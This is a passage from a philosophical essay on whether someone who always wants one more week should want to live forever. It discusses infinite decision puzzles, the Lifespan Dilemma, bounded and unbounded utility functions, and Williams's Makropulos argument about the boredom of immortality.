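The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose view Budolfson discusses, lets the man keep his circular preferences. She requires only that he end up with a setting he would class as, say, fantastic rather than terrible, even though he would always prefer the next one. Her advice differs little from that of the orthodox view, because the fantastic settings are the ones around the peak. The orthodox explanation seems better for this case, since it needs only arithmetic and the assumption that each setting has a value. If it is right, someone can sincerely accept every step and be wrong about at least one of them.

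### Wine that always improves

The self-torturer has a finite number of settings, so one of them can be the best, but an endless series may have no best member. In a 1983 paper quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013), the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when its owner should drink it. If she is immortal and has only one bottle, she would always do better to wait another year than to open it now, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

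The immortal's preferences are transitive. She prefers drinking the wine in year 2 to drinking it in year 1, year 3 to year 2, and so on, which means she prefers any later year to any earlier one. But the induction covers only years, so it doesn't establish any preference about never drinking it.

Let drinking the wine in year n be worth u(n) = 1 − 1/2ⁿ. The values are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and each is higher than the last, because

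u(n + 1) − u(n) = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is greater than 0.

As n grows, u(n) approaches 1. Let U be the value of never drinking the wine. No comparison between one year and the next includes U, so those preferences are consistent with a U of 1, 0 or minus a million. In the wine case, U is 0 because an unopened bottle gives no pleasure.

Getting from the years to "never" requires another premise, that the value of the limit is the limit of the values. Mathematicians need a similar premise when they extend induction beyond the whole numbers. Besides a first case and a step, they have to prove that a statement true of everything before a limit is also true at the limit. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls the drop in cases like the wine "discontinuity at infinity" and compares it to having intransitive preferences. People with these preferences can fall victim to a money pump, although none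 of their preferences is obviously irrational.

The owner can't follow a rule to choose the best year, because no year is best. In *Against Optimality*, a later paper about how robots should plan, Pollock argues that if every plan could be improved by adding to it, such a rule would forbid them all. He considers this absurd and concludes that finding the best plan can't be the aim. The owner should therefore open the bottle in some year, even though a later year would have been better. If she waits until year 10, she gets more than 99.9% of the value she could ever hope for.

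Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God lets someone choose any finite lifespan. If each extra year adds less value than the last, and the total can never pass some ceiling, she should pick a very large number. If every year adds the same amount, there is no ceiling. Each extra year is an improvement, but whatever number she picks, she could have chosen a far better life.

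### Satan's Apple

The same paper contains a puzzle in which the endless series ends in disaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces, and Eve may take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Above all she wants to stay, and after that she wants to eat as much apple as possible. Satan tells her to consider piece 1 by itself. If she takes only finitely many others, she can add piece 1 and still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she will have to leave anyway and might as well have the extra piece. So she should take piece 1 whatever else she does. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

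Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve should reject the argument if she decides about all the pieces at once. When one option in each choice is better whatever she does in the others, always picking that option gives her the best combination if there are finitely many choices, but may give her one of the worst if there are infinitely many. She should take some large finite number of pieces, though one more would be better whatever number she chooses.

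Suppose instead that Eve decides about one piece at a time. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she can't, she will finish the million and find that taking the next piece is still better. And if she is sure that her present choice has no effect on her later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece. On their view, she suffers because she can't bind herself, not because she is irrational. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. The defence is uncomfortable because Eve can foresee the result from the first piece.

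Ruth could partly bind herself by refusing, in writing, any treatment after her 90th birthday. This would protect her if accepting later treatments would leave her in a state she would hate. But it could deprive her of many good years, since she doesn't face Eve's penalty for taking too many.

In another of the paper's puzzles, a man called Donald is in purgatory. God offers him two days in heaven if he first spends a day in hell. At the end of that day, and of each further day in hell, God offers him two more days in heaven for another day in hell. If a day in heaven is worth +1, a day in hell −1 and a day in purgatory 0, Donald gets a total of 2n − n = n by accepting n offers and then refusing, so each further offer looks worth accepting. But if he always accepts, he stays in hell forever and never gets to heaven.

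### What "as long as possible" means

Bricker, who wants to live forever, argues that some lives would be longer than an endless series of years, so choosing an endless life may not settle how long to live. He imagines stretching out the last hour of 1999. The first half-hour takes a year, the next quarter-hour takes another, the next eighth of an hour takes a third, and so on. Midnight then comes after infinitely many years, and life goes on after midnight. If this is conceivable, a person could live through one endless series of years and begin another.

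An extra year can then defeat one of the two wishes that Bricker distinguished, never to reach a last year, without advancing the other, to have as many years as possible. Suppose someone lived one year for every whole number and then exactly one more. The extra year would give her life a last year, but by Cantor's way of counting she would live no more years than without it, because adding one to an infinite number doesn't make it larger.

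There is no largest infinity. Bricker thinks that for every number of years, however large, a life of that many years is possible, so "as long as possible" doesn't pick out any length. He also can't want a life longer than every number of years, if a life has to last for some number of years. He considers "ageless" worlds, which last longer than any number of years, but rejects them because he finds it absurd that something could last for no particular length of time.

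Instead he analyses his wish as an endless series of wishes: for each number of years, he wants to live longer than that. He compares himself to a woman he knew who wanted to memorize as many digits of pi as possible. She could in principle memorize more than any given number of digits, so each of her wishes could be satisfied, but not all of them together. Bricker's utility function would rank longer lives higher without ranking any life highest, much as the wine's owner ranks later years higher without ranking any year highest.

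Bricker notes that this works only if a person can want each of several things without wanting all of them together. So although he is keen to live forever, even he has to reject the general rule that would take Ruth from wanting each further week to wanting an endless life. He also says that people who don't share his wish for ever larger infinities of years are not irrational.

The philosopher Aaron Segal objected that a longer life need not be better, because the same experiences could fit into a finite time if each stage were shorter than the last. Bricker replies that this doesn't work for a life with more stages than there are whole numbers. For shorter lives, including an endless life with only as many stages as there are whole numbers, Segal's objection raises the question of whether people want more years or more experiences.

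### Days that a person enjoys as they come

Living another day differs from waiting another year for wine because people can enjoy the day itself. If each good day is worth 1, then after n good days Ruth has had n units of value that nothing later can take away, whereas the wine's owner has had none after n years of waiting. An endless series of good days would also contain all the days of any shorter life, and more. So if Ruth cares only about the total, she should rank an endless good life above every finite one.

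She may, however, think that a life needs an ending. Each extra year might then make a finite life better, while an endless life would still be worse than any finite one. This ranking depends on what she values about a life as a whole. None of her weekly choices would reveal it, because her preferences between finite lives would be the same as those of someone who only adds up days.

Going a step too far also usually does less harm in life than on the self-torturer's dial. He can't return to a lower setting, so he has to live with the extra pain. If Ruth lives a month longer than she should have, and can still stop, the harm is limited to that month. This is a good reason to keep going when in doubt, but it depends on her noticing that things have gone wrong. If an illness made each week imperceptibly worse than the last, she might keep accepting another week long after she would once have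 wanted to stop.

Gorman describes people who reason that if they enjoy life now, the number of days, years or centuries they add should make no difference. They are right that the next good day is worth having, but a risk of endless misery makes it much harder to compare an endless life with a finite one. Suppose an endless life has a 97% chance of being infinitely good and a 3% chance of being infinitely bad. Its expected utility would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, so Ruth can't use the usual calculation to decide whether to choose it.

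Even in an ordinary life, people spend some days mostly putting off something good. Suppose Ruth agrees to a month of gruelling treatment because it should give her two good months afterwards. When the month ends, her doctors offer another month of treatment for two more good months. She can have the good months only after all the treatment is over. If the doctors keep making this offer, she could, like Donald, accept it each time for a sensible reason and never reach the good months.

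## The Lifespan Dilemma: trading probability for longer life

Ruth's gruelling treatment took a month from her at a time but never put her life at risk. Suppose instead that a treatment doubles her remaining healthy years but has a 1% chance of killing her immediately. If she has 20 good years left, she might well accept it. With the same risk, the next treatment would increase her remaining years from 40 to 80, and the one after that from 80 to 160. If the first was worth the risk, the others seem to be as well. But her chance of surviving 459 such treatments is below 1%.

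In *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky took this kind of bargain to an extreme. He built on an objection by the computer engineer Wei Dai to utility functions that rise without limit as life gets longer. Dai pointed out that someone with such a function would swap an 80% chance of a very long life for a near-zero chance of a sufficiently longer one. Most people would refuse that swap, but Yudkowsky saw that he could divide it into small trades they would be inclined to accept.

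### Omega's offers

You start with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. A salesman approaches on behalf of Omega, an imaginary being who always keeps its promises. For one penny, he offers you a 79.99992% chance of living for 10^(10^(10^10)) years instead. Your chance of survival falls by one part in a million, and your new lifespan is a 1 followed by as many zeros as there were years in the old one. Further trades are free, and each reduces your chance of survival by the same proportion and extends your lifespan in the same way.

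After n trades, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.999999ⁿ.

| Trades accepted | Chance of surviving the hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 12,579 | 79% |
| 693,147 | 40% |
| 4.4 million | 1% |
| 13.6 million | 1 in a million |
| 2.3 billion | 1 in 10^1000 |

Yudkowsky's customer goes to the last row. By then the promised lifespan is a tower of about 2.3 billion tens, each the exponent of the one below, but the customer will almost certainly be dead within the hour. The salesman offers to restore the original gamble for another penny. The customer agrees and, like someone caught in a money pump, has now paid two cents to return to the start. The salesman then proposes a new series in which the lifespans grow even faster and each step cuts the probability by only one part in ten billion. When the customer balks, the salesman points out that refusing the whole path requires refusing some particular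 step.

### Bounded and unbounded utility

Let dying within the hour have a utility of 0, and let u(L) be the utility of living L years. Swapping a lifespan of L for a longer one, M, raises expected utility if

0.999999 × u(M) > u(L).

So the longer life has to be better by only slightly more than one part in a million. The current chance of survival appears on both sides and cancels out, so a customer who is down to a one-in-a-million chance has as much reason to trade as one who still has an 80% chance.

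If utility is proportional to years, every trade passes this test easily. Yudkowsky also considers a customer for whom each tenfold increase in lifespan adds the same amount of utility. Even for her, the first trade raises utility from 10 billion to 10^(10 billion).

The customer eventually stops trading if her utility grows slowly enough. If it equals the height of the tower of tens, it starts at 3 and rises by 1 with each trade. After about a million trades, one more ten is no longer worth the risk, and she stops with a 29% chance of survival. But the salesman can tempt her again by adding two tens at a time, then three. A commenter on the post who appears to be Dai argues that this will work on anyone whose utility has no ceiling, because however good their present lifespan is, some longer one is better by more than one part in a million.

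A bounded utility function has an upper limit. One example is u(y) = y/(y + 1,000), where y is the number of years lived. A life of 1,000 years has a utility of 0.5, one of 9,000 years has a utility of 0.9, and no life reaches 1. The lifespan that Omega's customer starts with has a utility so close to 1 that no extension could raise it by one part in a million, so she refuses the first trade.

Other bounded utility functions may justify some trades, but only down to a minimum chance of survival. Each accepted trade raises the product of the chance of survival and the utility of the lifespan. This product starts at 0.8 × u(L), where L is the original lifespan, and utility cannot exceed the ceiling, so the chance of survival can never fall below 0.8 × u(L) divided by the ceiling. If the original lifespan is worth at least half the ceiling, the customer will always keep at least a 40% chance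 of survival, whatever Omega promises.

Under the function y/(y + 1,000), a longer life is always better than a shorter one. Someone with this utility function would accept all of Nagel's weekly offers, and could share Bricker's wish to live longer than any number of years he might name. A person can therefore want more life without limit and still refuse Omega's first trade. Nagel's weekly offers and Ruth's mornings involve no gamble, so accepting them doesn't settle whether someone would take Omega's trade.

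### Where to get off the path

Yudkowsky wrote that the dilemma "actually confuses me", although he thought some similar puzzles had obvious answers. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, concludes that escaping the dilemma seems to require either a bounded utility function or giving up the rule of maximizing expected utility.

Several readers of the original post would accept every trade. Another would stop at a survival chance of about 79%, because the difference between a one-in-five and a one-in-four chance of dying soon seemed huge. Someone asked why the limit should be 78.5% and not 78.499%. The answer was that everyone's preferences are arbitrary somewhere. This is a fair reply about the exact number, but it doesn't explain why trade 12,580 is worse than trade 12,579, when the terms are the same and the gain is far larger.

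One possible answer is that the customer is choosing a policy for the whole series. *puzzles for some*, a forum post about a similar run of gambles, endorses a stopping policy because it strikes an acceptable balance between risk and reward, and denies that each choice has to express an attitude to expected payoffs. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested leaving the stopping point to chance by accepting each new offer with a probability of 99.999%, which would give about 100,000 trades on average and an overall survival chance of about 73%. Such a policy gives up the step-by-step use of expected utility, but that seems reasonable for a person who knows that the offers will keep coming. Like the self-torturer, she has to stop somewhere, and it does no harm if the stopping place is slightly arbitrary.

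Another proposal was to treat death as infinitely bad, so that no gain could justify any added risk of it. Someone objected that people accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road.

A commenter also objected to the prize, in an imagined conversation with Omega. The commenter asks whether a person who lost her lust for life would be free to kill herself, and Omega refuses because over such a long lifespan she would almost certainly do so. As with Moore's elixir, she would risk being trapped. That is a good reason for a real person to hesitate, but it doesn't solve the dilemma, because Yudkowsky could stipulate that every year will be a good one.

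One commenter raised a more basic objection to the readers who favoured a bounded utility function. The commenter argued that someone who cares about life without bound can't solve the problem by adopting a different utility function, because she would then be pursuing something other than what she wants. Suppose Omega offered, for a penny, to lengthen her life from a tower of three tens to a tower of four without changing her 80% chance. If her utility was already close enough to its ceiling, she should keep the penny, which the commenter also found absurd.

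Perhaps it is, but nobody has a clear idea of what either lifespan would be like. One reader said the difference between two such numbers meant about as little to him as the difference between a billion dollars and a billion and one. If that is really how he values them, and not just a failure of imagination, his utility is effectively bounded, but he has no obvious way to tell which it is.

### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

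Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, showed that the problem does not depend on expected utility theory. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket good for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is good for 100 years and works with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

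How many exchanges maximize expected utility depends on the utility function. With death that night at 0, three simple ones give very different answers:

| Utility of y more years | Exchanges accepted | Chance that the last ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| y | all 50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |
| 1 + log₁₀ y | about 1,000 | 37% |
| y/(y + 1,000) | 6 | 99.4% |

The person in the last row stops with a ticket for a million years and turns down one for ten million. The person in the middle row has an unbounded utility function, so a devil who increased the years faster could get her to accept as many trades as he liked.

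Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome features:

- Recklessness: however good a sure thing is, and however small a chance, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance of it better than the sure thing.
- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in the chance of getting it.
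- Non-transitivity: the ranking breaks the rule of transitivity, as the self-torturer's preferences do.

If a ranking is not timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability. A series of such exchanges can therefore lower the probability from certainty to any level above zero, with each gamble better than the one before. If the ranking is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the original sure thing, so the ranking is reckless.

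Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but she is then open to money pumps like the salesman's.

A reckless person would give up a guaranteed 100 more years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast but finite lifespan. Recklessness also causes trouble with gambles like the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Suppose someone has two separate tickets for this gamble and opens one. Whatever finite amount it pays, she would prefer to swap it for the unopened ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before she opened either. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar gamble for every reckless ranking, whether or not the ranking uses expected utility.

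They also show, using weak further assumptions, that a reckless person must prefer any chance, however small, of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Her main reason not to smoke would then be that she might live until someone discovered how to give her infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

Yudkowsky had come close to this view in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), where he wrote that losing a possible infinite future would outweigh all the finite mistakes of a lifetime. He denied that this was a form of Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite. He thought Pascal's wager fails because the probability is tiny and other possible gods offer opposite rewards, whereas many simple laws of physics would allow computation to continue forever. This defence is reasonable when the chance of an infinite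 future is substantial, but someone who is reckless about lifespan would have to pursue one even if the chance were one in 10^1000.

Timidity also has odd results. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is already very close to the ceiling on value. One gamble gives you those 10 billion years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another gives you 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10 billion years is close enough to the ceiling, you should choose the first gamble to avoid the extra second of misery.

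The right choice may also depend on things nobody can change. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of good lives in distant galaxies, which could bring the world's value so close to its ceiling that helping people here would hardly matter. Something similar can happen within one life. If y/(y + 1,000) gives the value of Ruth's whole life, including the years she has already lived, then at 60 she should prefer a certain 1,000 more years to a coin toss between 3,000 more years and immediate death, but at 10,000 she should prefer the coin toss. A commenter in *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a forum discussion of recklessness (there called fanaticism), constructs a similar reversal with a different bounded function.

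Beckstead and Thomas find all three options deeply unpalatable. They doubt that the value of extra years of happy life is bounded, and they find a bound even less plausible for other goods, such as the number of lives saved. For one person's lifespan, timidity looks like the least bad option. It is not so odd for the years Ruth has already had to affect the risks she takes for more, but it would be very odd to let a stranger die because life is going well in another galaxy.

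### Ignoring very small chances

One possible way to keep an unbounded utility function is to ignore tiny probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this rule fails in its usual form because it depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years could count as one likely outcome, or as many slightly different decades, each too improbable to consider. They repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and worst outcomes of each gamble, except to break ties.

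A reader of *The Lifespan Dilemma* had suggested a rough version of this, which drops the best 5% of outcomes and averages the rest. The rule favours a certain 50 years over a 1% chance of a million years with 20 years otherwise. But the reader noticed that someone following it can accept two gambles in sequence and yet reject them as a single offer. Under the rule, someone with $100 should take a 10% chance of multiplying it by 100, and after winning should take the same gamble again. Together these give a 1% chance of a million dollars, which the same person should have refused if offered it at the start. The reader proposed applying the rule to the whole plan.

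That helps, but not enough. If utility is proportional to years, a customer who applied the 5% rule to her whole plan would still keep trading until her chance of survival fell to about 5%, and a lower threshold would let her trade away even more of it. If she instead ignored small chances one trade at a time, she would be worse off than with no rule, because each trade adds less than one in a million to her risk of death and she would ignore that risk every time.

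Anyone choosing for Ruth may also not know which utility function is hers. Suppose her daughter is 99.9% sure that it is y/(y + 1,000), and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is y/1,000, which has no ceiling. If she weights the two functions by those probabilities, adds them and maximizes the result, she will accept all 50,000 of the devil's exchanges on her mother's behalf. Beckstead and Thomas derive the same result for people who are unsure which theory of value is correct. They show that under expected utility theory and a mild assumption about following the theories where they agree, any confidence at all in a reckless theory makes a person's own preferences reckless. They mention that people could instead follow the theory they find most likely. If the daughter did that, she would stop after six exchanges, with a ticket for a million years that was almost certain to work.

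## The Makropulos case: whether the wish to go on would last

Omega could stipulate that every year of the enormous lifespans it offers would be good. Bernard Williams argued that nobody could keep such a promise to a human being. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from Čapek's play about Elina Makropulos, whose father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir of life on her. In Williams's telling, she is now 342 and has been 42 for three centuries. She is a celebrated singer, but nothing gives her joy any more, and singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula over the protests of some older men.

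In her first century, Elina would presumably have said yes to another day as readily as Ruth does. Williams thought that what later happened to Elina would happen to anyone who lived long enough.

### Reasons to stay alive

His explanation depends on a distinction between two kinds of desire. A conditional desire matters to a person only if she is going to be alive. Ruth wants lunch and something for her headache if she is going to be here this afternoon, but she could want both while wishing her life would end. A categorical desire, such as wanting to see her granddaughter grow up, gives her a reason to stay alive. Williams imagines someone who considers suicide and decides to go on. The desire that settled the matter can't have been conditional on her being alive, because she was deciding whether to stay alive.

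Most people have many such desires, and losing one rarely leaves a life empty. But Williams doubted that the bare desire to stay alive is enough for a person who is seriously weighing whether to go on. He thought she also needs to want something else that going on would bring. If he is right, Ruth's morning yes depends on her other wishes and will last only as long as they do.

MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, describes a "raw desire" to live that can outlast every reason for it. At 85 his mother had Alzheimer's disease and dismissed any plan more than about six months ahead as irrelevant. She still exercised, ate conscientiously and took her medicine every day. Someone like her might accept Nagel's weekly offers long after her categorical desires had gone. The step premise concerns what a person wants, so it could stay true of her after she had no reasons left to want more life, and an observer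 who saw only her choices would not notice that the reasons had gone.

### A constant character or a changing one

Tanyi and Karlander's *Immortal Curiosity* (2013) presents Williams's argument as a dilemma. Williams sets two conditions for a life that a person could reasonably want to continue forever. She must be the one who lives it, and it must relate adequately to the aims she now has in wanting to survive. The dilemma has two sides because her character will either stay the same throughout this life or change.

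If her character stays the same, she will want only a limited range of things, and given enough time she will get each of them or lose interest in it. Then she has no reason to go on. This can happen even in a finite life, if it is long enough to exhaust the range. According to IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler likewise objects that Williams's examples are not really about immortality.

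Gorman, in *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, gives Williams a better argument than the one people attack when they reply that the world keeps producing new things to do. There may be infinitely many pursuits, but each person can take a real interest in only some of them. Someone may want to love opera for her grandmother's sake, go again and again, and never come to like it. Needing a new interest doesn't create one either. A hobby adopted just to make eternity bearable would be like an airline passenger's "interest" in finding her seat, which she has only because she wants to get to London.

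Gorman also distinguishes ordinary boredom, which passes, from "insurmountable boredom," in which a person correctly feels that nothing could hold her interest. This answers the objection that people put up with boredom all the time, because the boredom they put up with is the kind that passes.

Her character might instead change enough to keep giving her new desires. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, illustrate the difficulty with a case from Jeff McMahan. A 20-year-old will die within five years unless she takes a cure that will give her about 60 more happy years. The cure will also transform her personality. She will hate the sports she now likes, love the music she despises and lose touch with her closest friends. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Williams took bodily continuity to be enough for personal identity, so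 he would accept that the cured woman is the same person. But on his view, the 20-year-old may have no reason to look forward to the cured woman's life.

Williams's objection applies to different parts of the induction depending on whether Ruth's character stays the same or changes. If it stays the same, and her wish to live depends on her categorical desires, there will be a week in which she wants another week, followed by one in which she doesn't, so the step premise is false. If her character changes, the premise may hold forever, since each later Ruth will want another week for her own reasons. But those reasons may mean nothing to Ruth at 60, so she may not want those weeks now. Williams therefore has an objection even if the person alive in the year 5000 will be glad to carry on.

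He is less convincing about change than about constancy. Sophie-Grace Chappell, whose reply Pereira and Timmerman report, points out that a person's projects need not all end together and can overlap like the threads in a rope. Unlike McMahan's patient, Ruth would change gradually and partly through her own decisions. Gradual change can still be unwelcome, since most people would object to becoming political extremists even if it happened slowly.

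If Ruth made repeated choices like Nagel's, she would need to look ahead only to the next stretch of life, with whatever desires she had by then. Tanyi and Karlander answer on Williams's behalf that some features of a person's character are beyond her control, such as the things she could never bring herself to do. Only an upheaval like Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus might remove these features, and it would cut her off from her earlier aims. But they admit that nobody knows how rigid such features are.

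David Benatar's objection is harder to answer. Children lack nearly all the categorical desires they will have as adults. As a boy, one of the survey's two authors wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what being a philosopher involved, but he surely still had reason to grow up. If a complete change of aims between 6 and 60 didn't count against Ruth's growing up, it is hard to see why a similar change between 60 and 114 should count against her living on.

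### Pleasures that do not run out

The philosopher John Martin Fischer, who doubted the constant-character half, distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from pleasures a person can repeat. Climbing Everest once may be enough, but people can keep enjoying good food, music, sex and meditation as long as they are varied and suitably spaced. *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) quotes Corliss Lamont, who said he had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it.

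They also describe a deliberately thin life, in which someone who never ages lives in comfort forever, with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, but without love, friendship or striving for great achievements. Fischer agrees that this life lacks much of what people care about, but finds it implausible that the person would have no reason to prefer living on to dying. This is the right claim to defend, because the step premise requires only that she prefer living on, not that she think her life is going well.

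These critics think Williams and his allies picture human projects as the books in a large but finite library. They object that new diseases will need cures and people will write new novels. Friends are also unlike books, since it would be bizarre to say that one had had many friends and got what there was to get out of them. The critics also think 300 years is far too short for everyone in Elina's position to lose interest in life.

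The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks even new things would eventually stop engaging us. After seeing billions of great paintings, a person might not be engaged by the next one, though she had never seen it before. Pereira and Timmerman generalize this into the principle that once a desire has been satisfied some number of times, satisfying it again yields nothing more. They object that the threshold looks arbitrary.

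Fading pleasures can undermine the wish to go on before they reach zero, though. Suppose the pleasures of a week are worth 1 to Ruth now and halve in value every thousand years. They will always be worth something, so if they were all that counted, she should always want another week. But if each week also brings aches and chores worth -0.01 to her, the total turns negative after about 6,600 years. Whether her wish lasts then depends on how fast her pleasures fade and how bad the aches and chores are, and for lives of that length both are guesswork.

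Gorman objects to the thin life for a different reason, that boredom comes from a lack of interest rather than a lack of pleasure. A person can be bored during an excellent dinner. An immortal needs something that stays interesting, and Gorman thinks there may be such things. Someone who wants to paint her best painting yet can want it again as soon as she has finished one, and each attempt can pose new problems. Someone who wants to do one good deed a day depends on other people's needs, which keep changing. Gorman is less convinced by the example of a musician who masters every instrument and then invents more, because a new instrument such as a trumpet with a slightly longer bell would add little challenge. Tanyi and Karlander's own answer to Williams is curiosity, since a curious person can keep the same character while the things she wants to know change.

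She might also avoid boredom by forgetting. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, argues that repetition bores people only if they remember the earlier occasions. A diner who doesn't remember eating the same dish at the same table may find it as exciting as the first time. Human memory already fades, and Greene suggests spacing very similar experiences at least a few hundred years apart. An endless life could then seem fresh at every moment.

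Gorman doubts that forgetting would be so convenient. Memory is selective, and what a person found most absorbing may be what she remembers longest. An astute immortal would also realize that she had probably mastered chess before, perhaps many times, and might find it futile to start again. Even within an ordinary lifetime, some people reread a favourite novel whenever it starts to fade from memory, while others don't see the point.

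Greene argues more generally that doctors already treat depression by altering the brain, and nobody thinks the patient becomes someone else. If boredom has a physical basis, future doctors could presumably treat it too. This might keep the step premise true for as long as the treatment worked, but it would also make Ruth's answers harder to interpret. If a drug made her say yes every morning however her life was going, her yes would no longer be evidence that her life was worth continuing.

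### Whether values need a deadline

As Greene reports it, Scheffler's own argument against immortality is that people's values presuppose a limited supply of time, so it doesn't depend on boredom. Beings who could not die would have no concept of loss, harm or danger, and so could not value health or safety as humans do. They could not even make decisions in the human sense, because humans always decide under limits on time.

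If Scheffler's argument is right, it applies to an immortal's first week as much as to her millionth. But it applies only to someone whose life has no end, or who believes it has none. A person who accepts Nagel's offers one at a time may still die or refuse a later offer, so as far as she knows, her time is limited. The argument is therefore an objection to the unbounded conclusion and to an irreversible elixir, but not to the step premise for anyone living under ordinary conditions.

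Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin rely on this gap. Medicine could at best provide what they call medical immortality, the ageless but still mortal life that Agar described, not true immortality. The longevity researcher Steven Austad put the average lifespan of a medical immortal at 5,775 years. If the yearly risk of death is constant, that means about an 84% chance of living another 1,000 years and a 3% chance of living another 20,000. A person with those odds has plenty of time but can't safely put everything off.

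Greene defends even true immortality. An immortal could care more about the near future than the distant future, as most people do now. If she didn't care what happened more than a thousand years ahead, she would plan much as if she had a thousand years to live. This may well preserve her ability to value things, but it doesn't support Nagel's conclusion, because she has no wish now to be alive 5,000 years from now. She would keep renewing her wish to live longer without ever wanting to live forever.

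Greene also quotes Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, though they have little grasp of their own mortality. This is good evidence that a person can value things without thinking about death, but it doesn't show that adults' values would survive immortality unchanged. MacLean, who thinks Williams was wrong about boredom, believes immortality would alter what projects mean to people. Part of the value of a vocation comes from having chosen it over others, and an immortal could take up the others later. If the same people lived forever and no new generations followed, nobody could leave a legacy. Ruth might want every further week and still lose some of her present reasons for wanting them.

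### Certain, possible or impossible to foresee

Williams claimed that boredom was certain for anyone with a human character. If he had shown this, and also that people stop wanting to live when their reasons run out, he would have defeated the induction, because a single week in which the step fails is enough. But the replies about curiosity, repeatable pleasures and fading memory make that certainty hard to believe. People also vary greatly. The philosopher Frances Kamm reported that she never tired of art museums, and Derek Parfit that he never tired of *The Marriage of Figaro*, although both spoke from decades of experience, not millennia.

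The step premise requires that the wish to go on never fails. Fischer argues only that it need not fail, so refuting Williams does not establish the premise. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that Williams is right about everybody. If he is wrong, she thinks there is a 1 in 3 chance that she would never tire of life. Her chance of always wanting to go on is then 3/4 × 1/3, or 1 in 4. If Fischer persuaded her that Williams was certainly wrong, it would rise only to 1 in 3.

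Hauskeller (2021), in *When Death Comes Too Late*, doesn't contest the objections to certainty. On his reading, Williams needs to claim only that it is "not unthinkable" that people will run out of things to live for, and that if they do, they will have died too late. This possibility doesn't make the step premise false, but it leaves the premise unproved, and a mathematical induction needs it proved. An enumerative induction can still be made with lower confidence. How much lower depends on how likely people are to run out, and "not unthinkable" could mean one chance in two or one in a billion. People can also run out of things to live for at 70, so the bare possibility isn't a special objection to long lives, although a longer life leaves more time for it to happen.

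Gorman's point that nobody can yet assess the traits on which endless boredom depends does not show that boredom is either certain or unlikely. Burley's *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) similarly proposes that neither side of the debate has firm grounds for its claims.

Because of this ignorance, Williams can't be sure that Ruth wouldn't want another week in her 5,000th year, any more than Ruth can be sure that she would. The ignorance matters less for predictions about the near future. When Ruth says that 90 years would be enough, she is looking only thirty years ahead, and she can ask people who are already 90.

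Pereira and Timmerman object to treating a mortal life as the safe choice. Someone who refuses immortality risks missing infinite goodness, so they think a person who maximizes expected value is at least permitted to choose immortality. But if an endless life could also be infinitely bad, its expected value is undefined, so the rule neither permits nor forbids choosing it.

### If she can stop

Elina could end her boredom by refusing the elixir, and she did. According to the description of a podcast interview, Metacast's *We Should Want Immortality* (2024), Fischer favours radical life extension over true immortality because it leaves people the option of dying.

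The induction still fails if people have an exit, because a person who uses it no longer wants another week, which contradicts the step premise. But the exit greatly weakens Williams's case against accepting a longer life. Even someone who believed his whole argument could live 500 good years and end their life when it became boring. Boredom would then be a reason to die eventually, but not at the usual age.

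Hauskeller's worry would still apply to the time between running out of reasons to live and dying. Ruth might find it hard to tell when that time had begun, because temporary and permanent boredom can feel the same. Waiting to make sure still seems the better choice, since ten bad years after a thousand good ones would be about 1% of her life.

The exit would help only if she could bring herself to use it. MacLean's mother kept taking her medicine even though she had no interest in being alive a year later. She was mostly cheerful, and it would be wrong to say she should have stopped. But someone in permanent misery could have the same raw desire to live, and she might accept every week offered to her while the exit remained available.

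## Surveys: how long people say they want to live

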